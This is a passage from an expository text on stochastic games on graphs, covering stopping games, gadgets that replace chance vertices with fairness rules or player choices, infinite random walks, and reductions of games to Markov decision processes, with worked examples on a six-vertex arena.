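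The two versions agree only on average. With a reward of 1 at every step and β = 0.9, the discounted sum is always 10. The total reward in the stopping game also averages 10, but it is 1 a tenth of the time and has a standard deviation of about 9.5. A player who wants to maximise the chance of getting at least 8, say, can't treat them as the same game.

### Why stopping games have a unique solution

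*Reducing Stochastic Games to Semidefinite Program Feasibility* (2024) calls a simple stochastic game stopping if the token almost surely reaches a terminal vertex from every start, whatever the players do. In such games the value equations have exactly one solution. These equations set the value of a Max vertex to the largest value among its successors, the value of a Min vertex to the smallest, and the value of a chance vertex to the weighted average of its successors' values.

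Without stopping, there can be infinitely many solutions. In the six-vertex arena, give b to Max, so that the equations are

x(a) = max(x(b), x(c)), x(b) = max(x(a), x(d)), x(c) = 1/2 + x(a)/4, x(d) = 3/5,

with x(t) = 1 and x(s) = 0. Any number y from 2/3 to 1 gives a solution with x(a) = x(b) = y. The true value is 2/3. The equations also allow 0.9 at a because b has 0.9, and 0.9 at b because a has 0.9, even though moving back and forth between them never gets the token to t.

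Suppose instead that after every move from a vertex other than t and s, the token goes to s with probability 1 − β and otherwise continues as before. The right-hand side of each of the four equations then gets a factor of β. The solution is unique by the following argument:

1. Take two solutions, and let D be the largest difference between them at any vertex.
2. If the values of the successors change by at most D, then their maximum, minimum and weighted average also change by at most D.
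3. The factor β reduces this change to at most βD, so the two solutions differ by at most βD at every vertex.
4. Therefore D ≤ βD, which is possible only if D = 0.

A contraction is an operation that shrinks all differences by a fixed factor. Sorin uses the same property to characterise the value of discounted games in which the players choose simultaneously.

A stopping game need not have a chance of ending at every move. But if it has n vertices, there is a number p > 0 such that the token reaches a terminal vertex within n moves with probability at least p, whatever the players do. Otherwise, the players could together keep the token away from the terminal vertices forever. Applying the equations n times therefore multiplies the largest difference between two candidate solutions by at most 1 − p, so the solution is again unique.

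Bertrand and colleagues show how to turn any finite stochastic reachability game into a stopping game whose optimal positional strategies are also optimal in the original. They put a new chance vertex on every edge, and it sends the token to a losing sink with a small probability ε. This works if ε is the smaller of 1/4 and 1/D²ᴷ, where K is the number of original chance vertices and D is the lowest common denominator of their probabilities. In the six-vertex arena, D = 20 and K = 2, so ε is 1/160,000.

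This method doesn't work for every related model. *The Stochastic Arrival Problem* (Webster, 2022) studies graphs that also have switching vertices, which send the token along their exits in a fixed rotation. In these graphs, reaching the target can take so many moves that even an exponentially small chance of stopping can lower the value from near 1 to near 0.

### Making any rational probability from fair coins

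The fair coins of Condon's simple stochastic games can produce any rational probability exactly, not just those at c and d. To send the token to A with probability 1/3 and to B with probability 2/3, flip twice. One of the four results leads to A, two lead to B, and the fourth starts again. This takes three chance vertices, each a fair coin:

| Vertex | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| f | to g | to h |
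| g | to A | to B |
| h | to B | back to f |

Let x be the probability of reaching A from f. Then x = 1/4 + x/4, so x = 1/3. A smaller gadget has only two coin vertices. At f, heads leads to g and tails leads to B. At g, heads leads to A and tails leads back to f. The equation for x is the same, but the average number of flips falls from 8/3 to 2.

Webster gives a general construction for a probability i/n. Let k be the smallest whole number with 2ᵏ ≥ n. The k flips give the binary digits of a random number U from 0 to 2ᵏ − 1. If U is less than i, the token takes the first exit. If U is at least i but less than n, it takes the second, and otherwise the flips start again. Each attempt has a probability greater than 1/2 of reaching an exit, because n is greater than 2ᵏ⁻¹.

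The number of vertices in the gadget grows in proportion to k, not 2ᵏ, because the vertices only need to track how many digits of U have arrived and how they compare with the first digits of i and n. A probability of 1/1000 needs 10 flips per attempt and tens of vertices. A chance vertex with more than two exits becomes a series of these gadgets. The first determines whether play takes the first exit; if it doesn't, the next determines whether play takes the second, and so on.

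The replacement gives each exit the right probability, but it doesn't preserve everything:

- It takes a varying number of moves, so it changes discounted payoffs.
- It might start again forever. This has probability 0, but a player who could win surely before may now win only almost surely.
- It can reveal hidden information. Chatterjee and colleagues consider two chance vertices that a player can't tell apart, one with probabilities 1/4 and 3/4, the other with 1/3 and 2/3. Two flips always settle the first draw, so a player who sees a third flip knows that the token was on the second vertex.

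Chatterjee and colleagues keep such information hidden by giving every chance vertex the same number of equally likely exits, several of which may lead to the same place. Here 12 exits are enough, but the number needed can be exponential in the size of the game's description.

### When both players choose at once

In Shapley's model, both players choose at once, and we can't simply let one go first. In matching pennies, the second player would see the first player's choice and win every time.

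A fair coin vertex has the right value for matching pennies, 1/2, but we know this only because we have already solved the game. For other games, no chance vertex with rational probabilities has the right value. Consider a game in which each player secretly chooses heads or tails:

- If the choices differ, Max wins.
- If both choose tails, Min wins.
- If both choose heads, a fair coin decides whether Min wins or they play again.

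Let v be the value. If Max chooses heads with probability q, Max wins with probability qv/2 + (1 − q) when Min chooses heads and q when Min chooses tails. Max does best by making these probabilities equal, which gives q = v and v² − 4v + 2 = 0. The only solution between 0 and 1 is v = 2 − √2 ≈ 0.586.

Simultaneous-move games often have irrational values, as Etessami notes in *Algorithmic Game Theory and Applications* for Shapley's games, but turn-based stochastic games with rational probabilities always have rational values. Chatterjee and colleagues conclude that no translation from simultaneous-move games to these turn-based games can preserve the value in every case.

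Simultaneous choice can also leave Max without an optimal strategy. If the last rule is changed so that two heads always lead to another round, Max can win with probability at least 1 − ε by choosing tails with a small probability ε in each round, so the value is 1. But no strategy wins with probability 1. If Max never chooses tails, Min can choose heads forever. If Max might choose tails in some round, Min can choose heads until that round and then tails. Max can therefore win limit-surely but not almost surely, even though the game is finite.

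### When can we do without randomness?

Chatterjee and colleagues ask, for each class of games, whether a game with chance vertices can always be replaced by one without them, and whether pure strategies achieve as much as randomised ones.

| Game | Can chance vertices be replaced? | Are pure strategies enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-based, both players see everything | no | yes, up to any small error |
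| Turn-based, at least one player has a partial view | yes | no |
| Simultaneous moves | yes | no |
| One player, with a full or partial view | no | yes |

When players move simultaneously, they can generate the randomness themselves. To replace a fair coin, each player chooses 0 or 1, and the token goes to one exit if the choices match and to the other if they differ. Either player can make both exits equally likely by choosing 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the other does. For n equally likely exits, each player chooses a number from 0 to n − 1, and the sum of the two numbers modulo n determines the exit.

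The same idea works in turn-based games if the second player can't see the number the first has chosen. In both cases the randomness comes from the strategies instead of the arena, so pure strategies are no longer enough.

This simulation is impossible if both players see everything and take turns. Without chance vertices, one player can then always win surely, so every value is 0 or 1, and no such arena can reproduce the value 2/3 at vertex a in the six-vertex example.

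A single player gains nothing by randomising. A randomised strategy is equivalent to a mixed one, so its probability of winning is an average over pure strategies, and at least one pure strategy does as well as the average. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that this holds even when the player sees only part of the current state.

### When chance decides who moves

In a random-turn game, a coin toss decides whether Max or Min chooses the next edge each time the token arrives at a vertex. We can turn this into an ordinary stochastic game with three times as many vertices by replacing each vertex with a chance vertex that leads to two copies of the original, one owned by Max and one by Min, both with the original exits.

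There is probably no simple reverse translation. Bahmani, Ibsen-Jensen and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Games with Randomised Control*, show that Max almost surely reaches a target in a random-turn game exactly when no path that avoids the target leads from the start to a vertex from which the target is unreachable. If such a path exists, Min might win every toss along it. Finding such a path takes very little memory, so the problem of deciding whether Max almost surely reaches the target belongs to the class NL.

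Deciding who wins an ordinary two-player reachability game is as hard as any problem in P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. If these games could be translated into random-turn games using only logarithmic memory, while preserving the probability of winning, then NL would equal P, which most researchers doubt.

Bahmani and colleagues also study games in which a single toss permanently decides who owns a vertex, either at the first visit or before the game starts. In one of their examples, the token can move from the start to either of two vertices, each of which leads back to the start or on to the target. Max wins with probability 1 if there is a new toss at every visit, 5/8 if there is one toss at each vertex's first visit, and 1/2 if all the tosses are made before the game.

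## Can the nature player be replaced by an opponent or by a fairness rule?

A turn-based game without chance vertices can't reproduce a value like 2/3, but we might still be able to use one to answer a yes-or-no question about a stochastic game, such as whether Max can win almost surely. That would be useful because many algorithms exist for games without chance.

Suppose Min takes over every chance vertex. If Min may choose any edge out of these vertices, nature becomes Max's opponent. Alternatively, Min may have to obey a fairness rule, under which a play that visits a chance vertex infinitely often must also take every edge out of that vertex infinitely often. Max wins any play that breaks the rule.

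### Random, hostile and fair

In the six-vertex example, suppose the token starts at a and Max only wants it to reach t or s. If Max always moves to c, Max wins almost surely but not surely, because the token could keep returning to a.

If c is hostile, Min can send the token back to a every time, and Max loses. Moving to b doesn't help Max, since Min can send the token back from there too. If c is fair, Min can send the token back any finite number of times, but not forever. A play that visited c infinitely often would have to take the edge to t infinitely often, which is impossible because the token can't leave t.

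The fairness rule does not restrict moves from vertices that a play visits only finitely often. If Max wants to reach t specifically, Min can move from a fair vertex c to s on the first visit.

| How c and d behave | Max wants t or s | Max wants t |
|---|---|---|
| random | Max wins almost surely, but not surely | Max wins with probability 2/3 |
| hostile | Max loses | Max loses |
| fair | Max wins | Max loses |

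Chatterjee and Henzinger note that letting Min choose at the chance vertices gives the right answer when the question is whether Max can win surely. Min can produce any play that the random draws could.

A fairness rule, not an opponent, is the right replacement for the nature player when the question is whether Max wins almost surely. Banerjee, Majumdar and colleagues (2022) prove in *Fast Symbolic Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games under Strong Transition Fairness* that Max wins the fair game from exactly those vertices where Max wins the stochastic game almost surely. They credit this form of fairness to Amir Pnueli, who called it extreme fairness.

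Engineers also use fairness rules where no probabilities are available. Without such a rule, a designer may find that no controller meets a specification, simply because the scheduler might never run one of the program's threads.

### Only the edges matter

The fair game is defined without probabilities, so the theorem implies that in a finite arena with a parity objective, whether Max can win almost surely depends only on which edges have positive probability. One direction of the proof is short. If a play visits a chance vertex infinitely often, it almost surely takes each of the vertex's outgoing edges infinitely often, because an edge of probability p goes unused for n visits in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Almost every play is therefore fair, so a strategy that wins all fair plays wins almost surely.

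For the other half, suppose Max can win the stochastic game almost surely. For parity objectives, Max can then do so with a positional strategy, and this strategy also wins every fair play:

1. Suppose Max follows the strategy and loses some fair play. Let U be the set of vertices that this play visits infinitely often. The largest priority in U is odd, and by fairness every edge from a chance vertex in U leads back into U.
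2. In the stochastic game, Min can copy the play's moves up to the point after which it never leaves U. The draws agree with this finite history with positive probability.
3. From then on, Min chooses at random among the edges that the play takes infinitely often. The token stays in U and almost surely visits every vertex of U infinitely often.
4. Max therefore loses with positive probability, which contradicts the assumption that the strategy wins almost surely.

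Sets like U, which the token need never leave, are end components, and they are central to solving Markov decision processes.

Because the odds don't matter here, Phalakarn, Pruekprasert and Hasuo (2024) make all the exits of a chance vertex equally likely in *Winning Strategy Templates for Stochastic Parity Games towards Permissive and Resilient Control*. They compute templates that describe infinitely many winning strategies, so a controller can switch to another strategy if a fault disables one of its moves.

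Fairness is still a weaker condition than randomness. Consider a coin vertex with exits q and r, both of which lead back to the coin. A fair play can alternate q, r, q, r forever, while a random play almost surely produces q twice in a row at some point. The theorem still holds because "q twice in a row" isn't a parity condition on these vertices. To make it one, we have to split the coin vertex into copies that record whether the last exit was q. If the fairness rule applies to each copy separately, it also forces q twice in a row.

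### Replacing each chance vertex with a gadget

Fair games need algorithms that handle the fairness rule. *Simple stochastic parity games* (Chatterjee, Jurdziński and Henzinger, 2003) translates stochastic parity games into ordinary parity games, which have no such rule. The translation replaces each chance vertex with a small gadget of vertices that belong to Max and Min.

For a Büchi objective, where Max wants to visit a set B infinitely often, the gadget is simple. A chance vertex that is already in B becomes a vertex of Min. At a chance vertex outside B, Min has two options:

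- Min picks the exit, but the token first passes through an extra vertex that counts as a member of B.
- Min lets Max pick the exit.

Min can send the token wherever chance might have sent it, but each time Min does so, Max gets a visit to B. Finitely many of these visits do Min no harm, but Max wins if there are infinitely many.

In the six-vertex example, the objective "reach t or s" is a Büchi objective with B = {t, s}, because the token stays on either vertex forever. Max moves from a to c. If Min keeps picking the exit to a, the token passes through the extra vertex infinitely often, and Max wins. If Min ever lets Max pick, Max chooses t and wins. If the objective is to reach t only, then B = {t}, and Max loses when Min picks the exit from c to s, because the token passes through the extra vertex only once.

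The full gadget handles any number of priorities, under the convention that the smallest recurring priority decides. At a chance vertex of priority k, Min names an even number j between 0 and k + 1. Max then accepts or refuses:

- If Max accepts, the token passes through a vertex of priority j and Min picks the exit.
- If Max refuses, it passes through a vertex of priority j − 1 and Max picks the exit.

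Max must accept 0 and refuse k + 1. Whoever picks the exit therefore passes through a priority that favours the other player. If the old game has d priorities, the new one has on the order of d times as many vertices and edges.

The earlier *Trading Probability for Fairness* (Jurdziński, Kupferman and Henzinger, 2002) used a related gadget to turn simultaneous-move games with reachability and Büchi objectives into turn-based Büchi games without chance. Later, *Combinations of Qualitative Winning for Stochastic Parity Games* (2018) used similar gadgets for games in which Max must meet one objective surely and a Büchi objective almost surely.

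The original gadget requires both players to see the whole game. *The Complexity of Partial-observation Stochastic Parity Games With Finite-memory Strategies* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2014) adapts it to games in which Max sees only part of the state. In this version, a third player who sees everything and shares Max's objective makes Max's choices inside the gadget.

### Why the gadget works for Büchi objectives

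Let p be the smallest positive probability in the arena, n the number of its vertices and N the number of its chance vertices. Suppose first that Max wins the gadget game from a set W of original vertices. Büchi games without chance have positional winning strategies, so Max can use one. The same moves win the stochastic game almost surely:

1. The token never leaves W. In the gadget game Min could pick any exit of a chance vertex, so all the exits of a chance vertex in W lead to vertices in W.
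2. Suppose Min always lets Max pick the exit at chance vertices outside B. The token then reaches B within n moves. Otherwise it would go round a cycle that avoids B, and Min could keep it there forever.
3. In the stochastic game, n draws in a row agree with Max's picks with probability at least pⁿ. From anywhere in W, the token therefore reaches B within n moves with at least that probability, whatever Min does.
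4. Since the token stays in W, this holds again after every n moves. The probability of avoiding B for kn moves is at most (1 − pⁿ)ᵏ, which tends to 0, so the token almost surely visits B infinitely often.

Now suppose Max can't win the gadget game from some vertex. Then Min can, again with a positional strategy, and can also stop Max from winning the stochastic game almost surely:

1. When Min follows this strategy, no play visits a member of B twice, counting the extra vertices as members. If one did, Max could repeat the moves between the two visits forever and win.
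2. Each time Min picks the exit of a chance vertex, the token visits a member of B that belongs to that chance vertex. Min therefore picks at most N exits during a play.
3. In the stochastic game, all the corresponding draws agree with Min's picks with probability at least pᴺ, whatever Max does. The remaining draws can't hurt Min, because they happen where Min would have let Max pick any exit.
4. When the draws agree, the token visits B only finitely often. Max therefore wins with probability at most 1 − pᴺ.

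This bound is the same for all of Max's strategies, so Max can't win limit-surely either.

Jurdziński, Kupferman and Henzinger prove their reductions with numerical labels, which also provide a quick way to check that Max wins a Büchi game almost surely. In a turn-based game, give each vertex a whole number or ∞. Outside B, a vertex with a finite label must satisfy one of three conditions:

- At a Max vertex, some successor has a smaller label.
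- At a Min vertex, every successor has a smaller label.
- At a chance vertex, every successor has a finite label and at least one has a smaller label.

Inside B, a Max vertex needs only one successor with a finite label, while all successors of Min and chance vertices must have finite labels. If these conditions hold, Max wins almost surely from every vertex with a finite label. For "reach t or s", the labels 0 for t and s, 1 for c and d, 2 for a, and 3 for b satisfy the conditions, so Max wins almost surely from every vertex.

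Solving the fair game directly can be faster than replacing the fairness rule with the gadget. Banerjee and colleagues compare the two methods for Rabin objectives, which list k pairs of vertex sets. Max wins if, for at least one pair, the play visits the first set only finitely often and the second infinitely often. With n vertices, their algorithm for the fair game takes on the order of nᵏ⁺²k! steps, each an operation on a whole set of vertices. The gadget multiplies the number of vertices by about k + 1 and adds another pair, which raises this bound by a factor of (k + 1)ᵏ⁺³, or 243 for two pairs. On a control problem with about 110,000 vertices and one pair, their program took 1.3 seconds, while an earlier tool that doesn't use the fair game took more than nine minutes.

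### What the replacement loses

Suppose Max again wants to reach t, but the probabilities at c are now 2/5 for t, 1/4 for a and 7/20 for s. The edges stay the same, so the fair game and the gadget game don't change. But always moving from a to c now wins with probability (2/5)/(1 − 1/4) = 8/15 instead of 2/3.

Min's best move at b also changes, from d to a. If Min moves to d, Max wins with probability 3/5. If Min moves back to a, Max can now win with probability 8/15, down from 2/3.

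| Probabilities of t, a and s at c | Value at a | Max's chance from d | Min's best move at b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 2/3 | 3/5 | to d |
| 2/5, 1/4, 7/20 | 8/15 | 3/5 | to a |

If Min went on moving from b to d after the change, Max could move from a to b and win with probability 3/5 instead of 8/15. Min can't learn this from the fair game or the gadget game, because in both versions they show only that Max can't win almost surely. With p = 1/4 and N = 2, the correctness proof gives a crude upper bound of 15/16 on Max's probability of winning the original game.

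Small errors in the probabilities have little effect as long as the edges stay the same. Chatterjee (2011), in *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games*, proves that the value then changes continuously with the probabilities. In turn-based games, an optimal positional strategy also remains nearly optimal after a small enough change. In the example, with the return probability fixed at 1/4, Min's best move at b switches when the probability of t at c passes 9/20. The move that is best just above 9/20 is still nearly optimal just below it.

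Adding or removing an edge can change the value abruptly. Suppose a vertex leads to the target with probability δ and otherwise back to itself. The token reaches the target almost surely for every δ above 0, but never when δ = 0.

Computing values therefore requires a translation that keeps chance. Berthon and colleagues turn a parity objective into a reachability objective using a different gadget, whose structure they take from Chatterjee and Fijalkow. Each move to a vertex has a small chance of going to a sink instead, which is winning if the vertex's priority is even and losing if it is odd. The chance is larger for smaller priorities, because in their convention the smallest recurring priority determines the winner. If the chances are chosen correctly, any strategy that is optimal in the new game is also optimal in the original.

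### Why infinite arenas are different

In a random walk on the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, the token always moves from 0 to 1. From any other number, it moves up by 1 with probability u and down by 1 with probability 1 − u, where u lies strictly between 0 and 1. The objective is to visit 0 infinitely often. The edges are the same for every u, but the probability of meeting the objective is 1 if u ≤ 1/2 and 0 if u > 1/2.

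Let r be the probability that the token ever gets from 1 to 0. It either moves down at once, or moves up to 2 and then has to come down twice, so

r = (1 − u) + ur².

The solutions are 1 and (1 − u)/u, and r is the smaller one. To see this, let rₖ be the probability of reaching 0 from 1 within k moves. Then r₀ = 0 and rₖ₊₁ ≤ (1 − u) + urₖ², so no rₖ exceeds the smaller solution, and neither does their limit r.

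If u is at most 1/2, then r = 1, so the token almost surely returns to 0 after every visit and therefore visits it infinitely often. If u = 2/3, then r = 1/2. The token returns at least k times with probability (1/2)ᵏ, so the probability of infinitely many visits is 0.

Both replacements give an answer that doesn't depend on u, so each is wrong for some values:

- With the fairness rule, Max loses for every u. The play 0, 1, 2, 3, … visits no number infinitely often, so it satisfies the rule without ever having to move down. This is the wrong answer when u is at most 1/2.
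- With the gadget, Max wins for every u. If Min picks the exit infinitely often, the token passes through infinitely many extra vertices that count for B. If Min stops picking, Max can keep bringing the token back to 0. This is the wrong answer when u is above 1/2.

The correctness proof for finite arenas relied on a minimum probability pⁿ of reaching B from any vertex in W, but the walk has no such minimum. When u = 2/3, the token returns to 0 from m with probability (1/2)ᵐ, which approaches 0 as the token drifts upwards.

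Barbot, Bouyer and Haddad (2024), in *Beyond Decisiveness of Infinite Markov Chains*, study decisiveness, which rules out this kind of drift. A Markov chain is decisive for a target if the token almost surely reaches either the target or a vertex from which the target is unreachable. Finite chains are always decisive. The walk with u = 2/3 isn't decisive for the target 0, because a token starting at 1 has probability 1/2 of never reaching 0, although 0 always remains reachable. A program that simulates the walk from 1 until the outcome is settled will therefore never finish about half of its runs.

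*Decisive Markov Chains* (2007) proves that an infinite chain is decisive for every target if it has a finite attractor, which is a finite set of vertices that the token almost surely reaches from every vertex. *Solving Stochastic Büchi Games on Infinite Arenas with a Finite Attractor* (2013) uses the same condition to characterise the vertices from which a player can almost surely meet several Büchi objectives at once. But whether a finite attractor exists can depend on the exact probabilities. In the walk, {0} is a finite attractor when u is at most 1/2, and no finite attractor exists when u is larger.

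## When does a stochastic game become a Markov decision process?

A stochastic game becomes a Markov decision process when only one player has choices left. The arena may give only one player choices from the start, or we can fix one player's strategy and ask how well the other can do against it. If both players want the same outcome, we can also treat them as a single player who makes all the decisions.

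### When the arena leaves one player without choices

The simplest case is an arena in which Min owns no vertices, or only vertices with one exit. Gimbert and Zielonka call this a one-player arena controlled by Max, and they give Max any vertices that Min still owns. In *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* (1966), Alan Hoffman and Richard Karp had already considered games in which one player is a "dummy".

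Only the vertices that the token can reach matter. If the six-vertex game starts at d, the token moves straight to t or s and stays there. No player has a choice, so this game is in effect a Markov chain, although a and b still belong to the arena.

The player who still has choices can be Max or Min. Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger call these two cases player-1 MDPs and player-2 MDPs in *A Survey of Stochastic Games with Limsup and Liminf Objectives*. The distinction is unnecessary in *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) because it gives each player a separate objective and defines an MDP as a simple stochastic game with one player.

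### Maximising and minimising

In the six-vertex arena, the values depend heavily on who owns a and b:

| Owner of a | Owner of b | Type of game | Value at a | Value at b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | Max | maximising MDP | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Max | Min | two-player game | 2/3 | 3/5 |
| Min | Max | two-player game | 3/5 | 3/5 |
| Min | Min | minimising MDP | 0 | 0 |

If Max owns both vertices, the best plan is to move from b to a and always from a to c. If Min owns both, Min can win by moving the token back and forth between a and b forever, because Max wins only if the token reaches t. Min doesn't have to get it to s. If Max's objective were to avoid s instead, then when Max owns both vertices, Max could win the same way, and both values would be 1.

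Zielonka shows how to find the vertices from which Min can be sure of avoiding the target in a minimising MDP. The method starts with a set that contains only the target. It adds every chance vertex with at least one exit into the set and every Min vertex whose exits all lead into it, and repeats this until nothing changes. In the example, this adds c and d and then stops, because Min can still move back and forth between a and b. The remaining vertices, a, b and s, form the safe set.

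Whatever Min does, the token almost surely either reaches the target or enters the safe set and stays there. Maximising MDPs have no such guarantee. The only vertex from which Max can't reach t is s, but Max can keep the token on a and b forever, so it reaches neither t nor s. This is why the value equations for Max have the false solutions described earlier. In a minimising MDP, setting the value of every vertex in the safe set to 0 leaves only the true solution.

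The asymmetry arises because the opposite of a reachability objective is a safety objective, which is a different kind of problem. Discounted sums have no such asymmetry, since minimising the sum is the same as maximising it with every weight negated. Parity objectives are symmetric too, because adding 1 to every priority swaps Max's winning and losing plays.

### Fixing the opponent's strategy

Suppose that Min has choices but commits to a strategy τ, and Max knows what it is. Max then looks for a best response, which is a strategy that does at least as well against τ as any other. If τ uses no memory, this problem is an MDP on the original vertices:

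- If τ is positional, we keep the edge that τ picks at each Min vertex and delete the others.
- If τ is randomised, we turn each Min vertex v into a chance vertex that sends the token to w with probability τ(w | v).

Etessami calls the game that remains after fixing one player's strategy the "residual game". In the example, Min's strategy at b affects Max's chances as follows:

| Min's strategy at b | Max's best chance from a | Max's best chance from b |
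|---|---|---|
| always to d | 2/3 | 3/5 |
| to a or d with probability 1/2 each | 2/3 | 19/30 |
| always to a | 2/3 | 2/3 |

In the middle row, b has become a chance vertex. Its value is 1/2 · 2/3 + 1/2 · 3/5 = 19/30, which is less than 2/3, so Max should still move from a to c.

The value of such an MDP is only an upper bound on the value of the game, because Min might do better with another strategy. Fixing a strategy for Max gives a lower bound in the same way. The earlier proof that the value at a is 2/3 combined two such bounds, and the same strategies show that the value at b is 3/5.

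We can also fix Min's strategy when the players choose simultaneously, even though such games cannot generally be translated into turn-based ones. Averaging the transition probabilities for each of Max's actions over Min's random choice gives an MDP in state-action form. In Sorin's equations for discounted games, the value at each state is the value of a small simultaneous game. With only one player left, this becomes a maximum over that player's actions.

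### Why the probabilities stay the same

Let τ be a memoryless strategy for Min, and let v₀ be any start vertex. We want to show that any strategy σ for Max gives the same probabilities from v₀ in the game against τ as in the MDP we get by fixing τ.

1. Consider a history h that ends at u, and the probability that the token moves to w next. If u belongs to Max, this is σ(w | h) in both models. If u was a chance vertex from the start, it is p(w | u) in both. If u belongs to Min, it is τ(w | u) in the game, and we gave u the same odds in the MDP.
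2. The probability of a cylinder is the product of these move probabilities. All the factors agree, so every cylinder has the same probability in both models.
3. The cylinders determine the whole measure, so the probability of any objective and the expectation of any payoff are the same too.
4. The value of the MDP at v₀ is the supremum of Max's winning probability over all σ. By step 3, it is also the supremum of what Max can achieve against τ in the game. A strategy is therefore optimal in the MDP exactly when it is a best response to τ.

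The MDP can have fewer edges than the game and therefore fewer histories, but this doesn't affect the supremum. A strategy for the MDP becomes a strategy for the game if we add arbitrary choices after the missing histories, which have probability 0 against τ.

Fixing τ preserves the whole distribution over plays, not just the expected payoff, so it also works for players who want something other than the highest expected payoff. Gimbert and Zielonka define best responses for any ranking of these distributions, including rankings that don't come from an expected payoff.

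### Opponents with memory

Now suppose Min has finitely many memory states. For example, Min might return the token from b to a on the first visit and send it to d on every later one. The MDP has to record Min's memory, so its vertices are pairs (v, m) of a vertex v and a memory state m.

If the token moves from v to w while Min's memory state is m, the update rule gives a new memory state m′, and the MDP moves from (v, m) to (w, m′). Max chooses w if v belongs to Max. At a chance vertex, w has probability p(w | v), and at a Min vertex it has probability τ(w | v, m).

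If the updates are not random, the starting memory state and the moves determine all later memory states. Each history of the game therefore corresponds to exactly one history of the MDP, with the same product of probabilities, so the proof still works. Max can also keep track of m, because Max sees every move and knows the strategy.

In the example, two memory states are enough, which makes 12 pairs of a vertex and a memory state. If the token starts at a, it can reach 11 of them. The exception is d with the first memory state, because Min always returns the token the first time. Max's best chance from b is 2/3 on the first visit and 3/5 on later ones.

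In *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games*, Zhu and Lin (2025) study strategies that depend only on the current state and the last K steps. They prove that if no opponent looks back more than K steps, a player with discounted payoffs has a deterministic best response that looks back no further. The MDP can still be large. If two players each choose between two actions every round, the last ten rounds have 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible histories.

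Tit-for-tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, needs only K = 1. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Suppose that each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player who faces tit-for-tat then has an MDP with two states, one where the opponent is about to cooperate and one where the opponent is about to defect. The best response depends on the discount factor λ:

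| Discount factor | Best response | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| λ ≤ 1/4 | always defect | 5 + λ/(1 − λ) |
| 1/4 ≤ λ ≤ 2/3 | alternate, starting with a defection | 5/(1 − λ²) |
| λ ≥ 2/3 | always cooperate | 3/(1 − λ) |

### When the memory is hidden or infinite

If Min's memory depends on hidden random choices, Max can't keep track of it. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that Max then faces a partially observable MDP, in which the player doesn't see the whole current state.

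For example, under the changed odds at c from the previous section, always moving from a to c wins with probability 8/15. Before the game, Min secretly tosses a fair coin to choose between always moving from b to d and always moving from b to a.

Starting from a, Max should move to b once. If Min moves to d, Max wins with probability 3/5. If the token comes back, Max knows that Min will always return it, and switches to c. This strategy wins with probability 1/2 · 3/5 + 1/2 · 8/15 = 17/30. No memoryless strategy does as well. Always moving to c wins with probability 16/30, and always moving to b wins with probability 9/30. A memoryless strategy that randomises at a can get arbitrarily close to 17/30 but can't reach it.

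We can turn a partially observable MDP into an ordinary one by replacing the hidden part of the state with a belief, which is the probability distribution of the hidden part given everything the player has seen. In the example, Max's belief that Min will always move to d starts at 1/2 and becomes 0 or 1 after one visit to b. In general, infinitely many beliefs are possible. Zhu and Lin show that a best response to a random choice among constant-memory strategies may not have constant memory, and that computing a best response is hard.

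If Min's strategy needs infinite memory, fixing it gives an infinite MDP. Zhu and Lin describe the general construction, in which each state contains the whole history. The probabilities still agree, by the same proof, but there may be no best response.

In the arena with the changed odds, suppose that on the nth visit to b, Min moves to d with probability 1/(n + 1)² and otherwise back to a. If Max always moves to b, the token never reaches d with probability

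(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)… = 1/2,

so Max wins with probability only 1/2 · 3/5 = 3/10. Max does better by switching to c for good after n returns from b. The probability of winning from a is then

3/5 − (1/15) · (n + 2)/(2(n + 1)),

which rises towards 17/30 as n grows. It is always better to switch later, but never switching is much worse. The MDP's value is therefore 17/30, and no strategy achieves it.

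### Players who share an objective

Suppose the owners of a and b both want the token to reach t. We can merge them into one player who owns both vertices. The result is a maximising MDP whose value is the highest probability of reaching t that the two can achieve together. If the players choose simultaneously, the merged player picks one action for each of them.

Separate players may not achieve this value. With the changed odds at c, the best joint plan from a is to move to b and then to d, which wins with probability 3/5. Suppose the owner of a always moves to c and the owner of b always moves back to a. They win with probability 8/15, and neither can improve on this alone. If the owner of a moves to b, the token comes back to a. A change at b makes no difference, because the token never gets there.

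In an example from Garrido-Merchán, two players choose simultaneously and both receive the same payoff:

| | Partner plays 0 | Partner plays 1 | Partner plays 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player plays 0 | 10 | −20 | 0 |
| Player plays 1 | −20 | 6 | 0 |
| Player plays 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

A merged player would choose action 0 for both players and get 10. But if the partner is still choosing at random, the three actions have average payoffs of −3.33, −4.67 and 1.33, so action 2 looks best. Two players who learn separately from such averages can therefore end up with 4.

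Merging players can be useful even when their payoffs differ. *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games* (2012) combines two players into a "meta-player" who maximises a weighted combination of their payoffs. For each choice of weights, solving one MDP gives the best joint strategy.

### Several players and Nash equilibrium

In a game with n players, fixing the strategies of all but one leaves an MDP for the remaining player. If the others use memory, the MDP also has to record their memory states.

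A strategy profile is a Nash equilibrium if no player can get a higher expected payoff by changing only their own strategy. Equivalently, each player's strategy is optimal in the MDP that the other players' strategies create. To test a profile, we solve each player's MDP and check whether any player could do better.

The two players who share an objective and win with probability 8/15 are therefore in a Nash equilibrium when the token starts at a, even though a better equilibrium exists. Zhu and Lin give two tit-for-tat players as another example. With the payoffs above, they are in equilibrium only if λ is at least 2/3, since otherwise either would gain by defecting.

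In a two-player game with opposite objectives, Gimbert and Zielonka define a pair of strategies as optimal if each is a best response to the other. Combining one player's strategy from one optimal pair with the other player's strategy from another gives a pair that is also optimal. This isn't true of Nash equilibria in general. With a shared objective and the changed odds, one equilibrium moves the token from a to b and on to d, and another moves it from a to c but would return it from b to a. If the owner of a follows the first and the owner of b follows the second, the token moves between a and b forever and both players lose.

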